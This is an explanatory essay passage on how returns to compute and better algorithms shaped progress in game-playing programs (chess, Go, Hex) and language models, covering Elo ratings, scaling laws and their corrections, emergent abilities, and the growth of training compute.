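Here d is a player's lead in rating points, and a draw counts as half a win. For a 60-point lead, d/400 is 0.15 and 10^(−0.15) is about 0.71, so the expected score is 1/1.71, or about 58.5%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Chess beginners are rated around 800, and the highest human rating so far is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from 2014.

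The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark, and its zero point is just as arbitrary. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) points out that ratings are also limited by the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, so ratings are uninformative there.

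### Looking one move further ahead

A traditional chess program examines its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. Programmers call each player's turn a ply. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching every line one ply deeper multiplies the work by about 35. Skipping lines that could not change the program's choice cuts that factor, at best, to the square root of 35, or about six.

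Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, measured how much an extra ply of search improves a chess program. His machine Belle could at first see four plies ahead and by 1978 eight, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*. In the 1970s he played versions of Belle against each other that were identical except for search depth. The three-ply version scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply version, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 Elo points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170. Both figures are rough because each match had only 20 games.

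*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports an overall gain of about 200 rating points per ply of search for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, though other accounts give 250. If each ply takes six times the compute, 200 points per ply is about 77 points per doubling of compute. Strength in this range therefore rose with the logarithm of compute, and above 2,000 points it rose more slowly than that.

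Later estimates for chess were mostly lower. Grace found a rule of thumb on chess forums that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates chess programs, doubled the processor speed of its test machines, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace subtracted what the extra cores and the new operating system probably contributed, and attributed the remaining 0 to 30 points to the doubling in speed. Go programs in the middle of the skill range gained about 260 points from a sixfold speedup, or 100 per doubling, and those at the top gained considerably less.

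### New software on old computers

The gains in historical records come from both faster machines and better programs. To separate the two, Michael Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, at the speeds of much older computers. He simulated each computer's speed by reducing the number of positions the program could search.

In 1997 Kasparov had a rating of about 2,850, and IBM used 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat him. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, and that better software had reduced the compute needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. His *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the work using recorded speeds for Stockfish on real processors, and moved the date to about 1997. Commercial programs on home computers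 did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so the better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.

The second experiment also shows diminishing returns to compute. Hippke halved Stockfish's thinking time twelve times and measured the loss in playing strength at each step. The measurements for single steps are noisy, so this table groups the steps in threes.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
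|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1,903 to 2,716 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2,716 to 3,030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3,030 to 3,240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3,240 to 3,302 | 21 |

The last column falls by more than nine tenths. It would stay constant if returns were logarithmic, so the returns are worse than logarithmic. This is probably partly due to the game itself, since very strong programs draw most of their games and no program can do better than perfect play. The gain also depends on the program. In an earlier test, Houdini 3 gained 79 points when it went from about 2 million to 4 million positions, while Stockfish 8 gained 28 from the same doubling.

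In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran the opposite test, giving old software more compute. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, processors at a similar price became about eight times faster. An eightfold increase in compute added 189 points to the old program's rating. That is half the 379-point gap between the two versions on a public rating list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions against each other. Hippke therefore credits hardware with 30–50% of the progress and software with the rest. Measured in doublings of compute, the split is similar, with three from hardware and five from software. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

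Hardware and software gains are harder to separate than these percentages suggest, because some software ideas need fast machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, lost more strength than Stockfish on slow computers, and he thinks some old machines could not have run it at all. Researchers who had thought of this approach in 1990 would have had little use for it until hardware improved.

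### Smooth curves in Hex

Jones studied Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. Hex has simple rules, and a researcher can make it harder just by enlarging the board. Jones used AlphaZero, a method from DeepMind that learns a game by playing against itself:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
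2. A search tries out the most promising moves, which leads to a better choice than the network's first suggestion.
3. The network trains on the improved choices and the results of the games, then the cycle starts again.

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play about 700 million matches. The best results followed the same pattern on every board. A network plays no better than chance until its training compute reaches a certain minimum, and then each tenfold increase adds about 500 points until play is perfect. Each step up in board size multiplies the minimum by four and the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves that Jones fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as he included more board sizes.

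Jones wondered whether performance would jump suddenly when a network learned some key insight. He found no such jumps, though he notes that this might be true only of games with such simple rules. The flat stretch at the beginning is still a kind of threshold, since anyone who tested only very small networks would have seen no improvement from more compute.

Five hundred points per tenfold increase is about 150 per doubling, so a player with twice the compute has an expected score of about 70%. Jones rounds this to two thirds and points out that the same figure comes from a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If you draw two numbers and your opponent draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so you win two times in three. Players with more compute might similarly win at Hex because they have more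 strategies to pick from, but Jones treats the matching figures as a coincidence until someone tests the idea on other games.

He also varied how many positions an agent examined before each move. An agent with ten times the training compute could play equally well while examining about one-fifteenth as many positions, for example four per move instead of 60. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take less compute than improving it through training, and the ratio surprised him. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. Language models can also trade training for thinking time, though at different rates.

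Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same logarithmic pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, this becomes a power law if you replace the rating with playing strength, a number whose ratio between two players gives the odds of winning. In Jones's Hex data, ten times the compute adds 500 rating points, which multiplies playing strength by about 18. The returns look modest or steep depending on which of these two equivalent units you use, as with the capability index.

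### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

For decades Go programs were much weaker than the best humans. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned from human games and then from playing itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned only from playing itself. DeepMind published these figures for the four main versions (TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks):

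| Version | Hardware used in play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui, 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| Beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| Master, beat world number one Ke Jie, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 of 100 games. Their 327-point rating gap gives an expected score of 87% under the Elo formula, close to the actual result. Training took far more compute than play. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

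Yudkowsky sees AlphaGo as evidence that AI can improve abruptly. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo contained very little that was new to AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Its techniques had accumulated one by one, but playing strength had not risen in step with them. He also stresses that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. That counts against the view that high skill comes from accumulated culture rather than the power of a single mind.

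Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), doubted that the first result was so sudden. DeepMind had assigned 15 to 20 people to the project, while rival programs came from one or two. AlphaGo's largest test configuration had 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. In the weakest configuration, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, the same software had a rating of around 2,200, only slightly above its best-known rivals, so hardware alone raised it from amateur to professional strength.

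The earlier trend was also steeper than many people assumed. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from past progress to predict superhuman play within four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Programs from Facebook and others were improving quickly with neural networks before DeepMind announced its result. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists several causes of the later gains, including neural networks from 2014, cheap access to many processors, and money from large corporations. Brundage concluded that it was not obvious whether AlphaGo had beaten the trend once the extra effort, data and hardware are taken into account.

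He wrote this the day before the Lee Sedol match, and his point about hardware does not fully account for the progress that followed. Master played on a twelfth as many TPUs as the version that beat Lee, yet its rating was about 1,100 points higher. Better design and more training must have made up for using less hardware during play, much as Jones later measured in Hex. Go programs therefore began improving much faster per year, but nobody has shown that they improved faster relative to the money and compute going in. The claim that one good idea caused the jump depends on that comparison.

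Computer chess has no comparable episode. For *Historic trends in chess AI*, the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018. The largest notable jump it found was in 2008 and was equal to four years' progress. The Swedish association upgraded its test machines that year, so some of the jump may have come from the new computers.

### How wide is the human range?

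Yudkowsky has long argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence by spacing a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein roughly evenly along it. He thinks the two humans belong very close together, because their brains are nearly identical, and that an AI could go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher of AI Impacts, compared this picture with the history of game-playing programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates beginner-level chess to 1957 and the first program rated higher than any human to 2006, a gap of about 49 years. The early figures come from charts without clear sources. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range, ending in 2017. Checkers programs took about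 40 years to get from good amateur to world-class play. Chess programs seem to have spent little time below the human range, since the first complete one may already have played like a beginner.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander, who had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing, reviews four ways to explain Grace's data:

- Harmful mutations could make people differ greatly even if their brains share one design. This is Grace's own explanation. You can make a machine worse by breaking a random part, which tells you nothing about how hard it is to build a better one. Alexander replies that the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.
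- The brain may be badly suited to chess. He imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft, and who builds a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Most people might play chess in this roundabout way, while masters can use more of the machine. But brains evolved to recognise objects and steer around them, and self-driving cars had also spent years between the worst and best human drivers.
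- A program may be superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others. Its average then falls in the human range, although Alexander finds it odd that this should happen so often.
- The human range may really be enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200.

Alexander thinks the last explanation fits the data best, though he finds it hard to believe. If it is right, AI progressing at a steady rate would take a long time to cross such a wide range. But if evolution produced that range in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as engineers who have one hydrogen bomb can make a bigger one by adding more hydrogen.

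The choice of contests also biases the comparison. A commenter on Alexander's post noted that people stage matches between humans and computers only where both have a chance of winning. Calculators, for example, never spent decades being about as good at long division as a bright teenager. AI Impacts likewise warns in *The range of human intelligence* that most of its cases are board games.

Years are a poor measure of how wide the range of human skill is, because a single good program given more compute can cross it much faster than the field as a whole did. In Hippke's experiment, 32 times the compute raised Stockfish 8's rating from 1,903, the level of a strong club player, to 2,977, above any human in history. By the benchmarks he collected, home computers gained about that much speed in five years during the 1990s. In less than two days of training, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves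 to beating the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. But researchers needed decades to create the software and hardware that made such quick crossings possible.

Grace's record is therefore strong evidence against expecting AI research at human speed to go from mediocre to brilliant within weeks. It is weaker evidence about what happens once a method works and its owners can multiply the compute. In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, though he noted that the period was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

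### From games to other work

Games suit computers in ways that most work does not. Their rules are complete and never change, so a program that searches ahead knows exactly what each move will do. Programs can also practice quickly. One version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, about 19 a second, and then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A drug trial, by contrast, takes years. The rules of a game also determine who won, but nobody has an equally exact way to score a business plan or a scientific theory.

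These conditions made the smooth curves possible, and the curves are a better guide to tasks that come closer to meeting these conditions. A computer can practise programming and mathematics somewhat as it practises Go, because it can run a program against its tests or check each step of a formal proof, but it cannot practise diplomacy that way.

Skill in one game also did not bring skill in others. DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but it trained a separate network for each, and none of them could do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. Brundage described progress up to 2016 as the development of general methods for building narrow systems. The cases in this section show that compute and better software can raise a particular skill far beyond human level, but they don't show that raising one skill raises the rest.

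Ratings can also mislead about how much a gain matters. In a contest, even logarithmic returns to compute can be decisive. At Jones's rate, 16 times the compute adds 600 rating points, which gives an expected score of 97% against an otherwise equal opponent. A company that wants a better battery has no opponent to outscore and may care only about how much the battery improves.

Even in a contest, the rating applies only when both sides start with the same pieces. A commenter on Hippke's last post asked how much missing material extra compute could make up for. The answer would be more relevant to a contest between a clever AI and people who already hold the money and the factories, but Hippke's experiments all used the standard starting position.

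## Language models and training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next word in existing text. The word that actually comes next is the right answer, so no human has to judge the prediction, and researchers can measure the returns to compute about as exactly as Jones did for Hex. The usefulness of a better prediction is much harder to measure.

### The forecast

Some people expected compute to be decisive long before such measurements existed. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. He compared the retina with programs that detect edges and motion, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. He expected affordable computers to reach that figure in the 2020s. Hardware reached it on schedule. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip for neural networks, can perform about 989 trillion simple operations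 a second. But Moravec's figure covers only running a mind, and training one takes far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used up to 6,144 H100s for about three months to train one model, Nemotron-4.

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, drew what he called "the bitter lesson" from 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers had built their own knowledge into programs and made quick gains. Then general methods that could make use of more compute overtook them. Sutton chose these cases with hindsight, so they don't show how often the lesson holds.

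In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made the bolder claim that intelligence is "just" simple learning units trained on varied experience at enormous scale. He wrote it after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern had expected the gains from size to taper off at around 100 billion parameters, but they continued. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Training the model cost roughly $5 million.

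### The first scaling law

A few months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had published a formula for these gains in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and scored each network by its loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), which is 0 when p is 100%, 0.69 when p is 50%, and 2.3 when p is 10%. A model with an average loss of 2.3 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

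When developers divide their compute well between a larger model and more training, the law is

loss = (K / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and K is a constant that depends on the text and on how it is cut into tokens. The small exponent means slow returns:

- Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, which is a cut of 3.4%.
- Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%.
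- Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) times the compute. That is 2^20, or about a million.

With the constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, increasing training compute a millionfold from one petaflop/s-day (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP) lowers the loss from 2.66 to 1.33. This reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of 14 equally likely options to fewer than four.

The network's proportions mattered little. A network with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers, a difference that one doubling of compute would roughly make up. This result covers only one design, the transformer, and doesn't rule out a new design that does much better.

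Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that their law had to fail at some point. They recommended spending most new compute on larger models, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. But under this approach, the training text grows too slowly to support the gains the law predicts. They estimated that the law would fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-4 used about 240,000, by Epoch AI's rough estimate.

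### A floor under the loss

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) described a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, they would multiply both by about 3.2, whereas Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text.

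"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to how the networks were trained. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a network as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, so the adjustments were still too large when they measured the loss partway through, and the loss was higher than it needed to be. The team had also worked mostly with much smaller models.

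To test the new recipe, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and was trained on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion). It scored 67.5% on the MMLU test of general knowledge, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

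Their formula has three parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. Nobody can know for certain which name a novelist will give the next character, so some loss always remains.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters.
- B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

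The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

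The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. Their error bars were so narrow that Hoffmann's team would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the problem came from averaging the errors instead of adding them, which made their fitting program stop too early. Rounding β to two digits also made the fit worse. The corrected formula agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used.

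The next table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and to imaginary successors, with size and data growing at the same rate.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.863 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 1.831 |

With the floor included, a million times the compute cuts the loss by 7%, whereas Kaplan's law would have halved it. No amount of compute would halve it, because the loss can't fall below 1.82. But if we count only the loss above the floor, ten times the compute removes a third of it and about fifty times removes half. As with the Celsius scale, the percentage depends on where we put the zero.

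Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the formula to the smaller of Hoffmann's runs and got a floor of 1.91 when fitting the loss and 1.89 when fitting its logarithm. Chinchilla's loss is 0.23 above the floor with the original constants, 0.16 with Besiroglu's, and 0.12 if the floor is 1.91. The formula also extrapolates badly. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used it to predict the loss of large runs from smaller ones, the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The last rows of the table therefore show what the formula gives and are not forecasts.

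Many developers now depart from the 20-token rule on purpose. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. This wastes training compute if the only aim is a low loss, but a small model uses less compute for each answer, which matters more to a company with millions of users.

### From loss to test scores

Users value a language model for what it gets right, and that can evidently change noticeably with a tiny change in loss. The corrected formula gives a predicted loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%, and Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on MMLU.

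Epoch AI has compared test scores with training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing gets 25%, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do no better than chance. Above that, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, they rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but vary much more around the trend.

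At 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, going from random guessing to 97% takes six tenfold increases, again a factor of a million. AI companies found a faster way to raise scores. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 70% on GPQA in September 2024, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best model in Epoch AI's table with a known compute figure, scored 51%. Epoch AI leaves o1-preview out of the trend because nobody outside OpenAI knows its training compute.

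The trend also mixes the effect of compute with that of better methods. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%. DeepSeek-V2 came out less than a year later and scored 42% with about a twentieth of the compute. A developer who reused old methods with ten times the compute might gain either more or fewer than 12 points.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in particular skills. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, which rises steadily without showing which inventions caused it. In 2022 this idea became an argument that larger models could bring surprises and dangers. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from small models. A 2025 survey, *Emergent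 Abilities in Large Language Models*, cites a list of 137 such abilities.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless every digit is right. As its accuracy on each digit climbs from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its chance of getting all ten right goes from under 1% to 3%, 11% and 35%. Anyone who saw only the second set of numbers would think the model had suddenly learned to add. Stanford HAI recounts that Schaeffer also produced a jump in a vision model by scoring it in a similarly harsh way, though nobody had claimed emergence for that kind of model.

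Many of the reported jumps are explained by scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers. The jumps still matter for tasks where partial success is useless. For example, a payment goes to the wrong person if one digit of the account number is wrong.

Some jumps in performance also remain when the score can change gradually. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve.

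More recent experiments suggest why abilities can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. The task was to add numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The two groups remained when the team used a continuous score. Larger networks were more likely to be in the first group, and that likelihood rose gradually with size. But researchers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. They could therefore see failure at several sizes followed by success at the next, and might conclude that the last size was a threshold.

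The researchers found something similar in real language models. They made 80 copies of a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, replaced the last layers of each with random values, and retrained them on news text mixed with exam questions. When 5% of the text was exam questions, most copies scored near zero because they could not answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times the size reliably reached that level at 10%.

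Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside small models during training. One task was to recognize a repeating sequence and continue it. In the models that learned it, the probability of a right answer stayed near zero and then rose sharply within a short stretch of training, at a different time in each run. The rise coincided with the model learning which parts of the earlier text to attend to. When the researchers copied that attention pattern into a version of the model saved just before the rise, that version could largely do the task too. All ten of the 160-million-parameter models learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did.

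So individual skills can appear abruptly for reasons unrelated to scoring. The models that showed this are thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times to check. But the finding is consistent with smooth scaling laws. If a model has 10,000 small skills to learn and learns each one abruptly at a different time, its average performance rises smoothly. Such abrupt learning would make it hard to predict when a model will acquire a specific dangerous skill. It doesn't suggest that all the skills will appear together, as a general leap in intelligence would require.

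### One curve, two verdicts

Sam Altman's statement that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources fits this record well. It is Kaplan's law in another unit. If we take the logarithm of both sides, the law becomes

−log(loss) = 0.05 × log(C) − constant

If a model's intelligence is defined as the negative logarithm of its loss, it grows with the logarithm of compute. Altman presents this as good news because the gains are predictable, so a company can estimate them before it spends the money.

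The philosopher Toby Ord looked at the same kind of law in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) and called the returns poor. If each tenfold increase in compute adds one point of intelligence, going from one petaflop/s-day to 1,000 adds three points. It also lowers the loss from 2.66 to 1.88. The next three points take a million petaflop/s-days, a thousand times as much compute as the first three. Altman and Ord would draw the same graph, but they disagree about whether the later points are a thousand times more valuable, which we can't determine from a loss curve.

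The value of a point depends on the job. Suppose one model makes a mistake on one step in ten, and a better one on one step in a hundred. The success rate on a single-step job rises from 90% to 99%. On a job that needs 20 correct steps in a row, it rises from 12% to 82%, which makes a useless product useful. If many valuable jobs require many steps, Altman can be right that steady gains in intelligence bring accelerating gains in value. Ord's verdict is more apt for work in which each small improvement is worth about as much as the last.

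In the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (June 2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker objected to treating intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff that you can have in different amounts". Aaronson asked him to imagine a simulated Albert Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster and so discovers special relativity in a few hours. Pinker replied that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster hardly helps. Scientists also have to wait for experiments.

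Pinker's first reply applies to blind search, where each doubling of the number of tries adds only about one bit. Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein would not search blindly, because he would have the real Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. The reply about experiments is stronger, because a physicist who thinks a thousand times faster still needs someone to build the particle accelerator, and so may speed up science by much less than that.

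Pinker also noted that GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak well after three years. Larger models have not closed that gap, since developers train them on even more text. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs. People now use its successors for both, although those successors came from better training methods as well as more compute.

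AI companies have bet heavily on Altman's side of the argument. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending shows what the company and its investors expect, but it doesn't measure what they got, and some of it went on serving customers.

### How fast training compute has grown

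Epoch AI has long estimated that training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year. GPT-4 used an estimated 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, which came out less than three years earlier, so compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between them. At fivefold growth a year, compute rises tenfold every 17 months. This growth lowers the loss by almost 8% a year under Kaplan's law and adds about eight points a year on GPQA on Epoch AI's trend.

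Training compute has since become a less reliable guide to how capable a new model is. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable, mainly because OpenAI had put more effort into training it to reason.

The evidence for the models of 2026 is mostly indirect, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret. OpenAI stopped publishing these figures with GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

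These figures suggest that fivefold growth can't continue for long unless chip production speeds up. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fivefold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, and after about two years they would be using all of it.

### Were the increases modest?

The large gains in language models came from large increases in compute. GPT-4 used about 67 times the compute of GPT-3. Meta used about 47 times as much for Llama 3.1 405B as for Llama 2 70B a year earlier, and the score on GPQA rose from 25%, the score expected from random guessing, to 51%. A fourfold increase, about the ratio between a human brain and a chimpanzee's, lowers the loss by 7% under Kaplan's law and adds about seven points on GPQA. No fourfold increase in a language model's compute has so far produced a gain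 anything like the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer. The scaling laws give no reason to expect such a jump, though one could still occur at a scale nobody has tried.

The costs looked modest at first. In 2020 Gwern mocked researchers who were unwilling to spend a ten-thousandth of the Manhattan Project's cost on one model. By late 2026 Anthropic alone was spending about as much on compute each year as the Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

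One gain required no additional training compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher by over seven percentage points on MMLU because Hoffmann's team had found a better way to divide compute between parameters and training text.

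## Better algorithms: how much one insight is worth

Hoffmann's team improved on Gopher without using more compute, and people who expect a sudden leap in AI often have this kind of insight in mind. Researchers measure such an insight by how much compute it saves in reaching the same score. Suppose a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP scores 60% on a test, and a year later a competitor reaches 60% with 10^24 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency has risen sixfold. The competitor can keep the saving or use the full 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a better model. On Epoch AI's trend for GPQA, ten times the compute adds about 12 points, so a sixfold efficiency gain would add about nine.

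### Estimates from past models

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) collected data on hundreds of language models and fitted a formula in which algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate. They found that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the total from that study as 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. (Spread evenly over 11 years, that is nearer 2.5-fold a year.)

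Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some laboratories have better algorithms than others in any given year, although the formula assumes they are all equally good. Companies also decide how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. Suppose a company with excellent algorithms leads with a modest amount of data, while a rival with worse algorithms needs a huge amount to keep up. Someone who can't see the algorithms will conclude that data does little, and will credit too much of the progress to the passage of time. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, that person will credit too little to the passage of time. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated at 93% or 16.5%.

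Controlled experiments suggest that the error could be large. They give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on loss, while Ho's fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it could be nine times too high. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would turn a tripling every year into an annual gain of about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons.

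*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by measuring the effect of compute only within families of models that share a recipe. It attributes any progress that extra compute doesn't account for to algorithms. Its central estimate is a sixfold improvement a year, which at constant compute would give 0.3 of the 0.55 capability units that the best models gain annually. But the estimate is about fourfold when based on the Llama 2 family and twentyfold when based on Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. Extra compute seemed to help less within the Llama 3.1 family, for reasons the paper doesn't explain, so more of the progress was attributed to algorithms.

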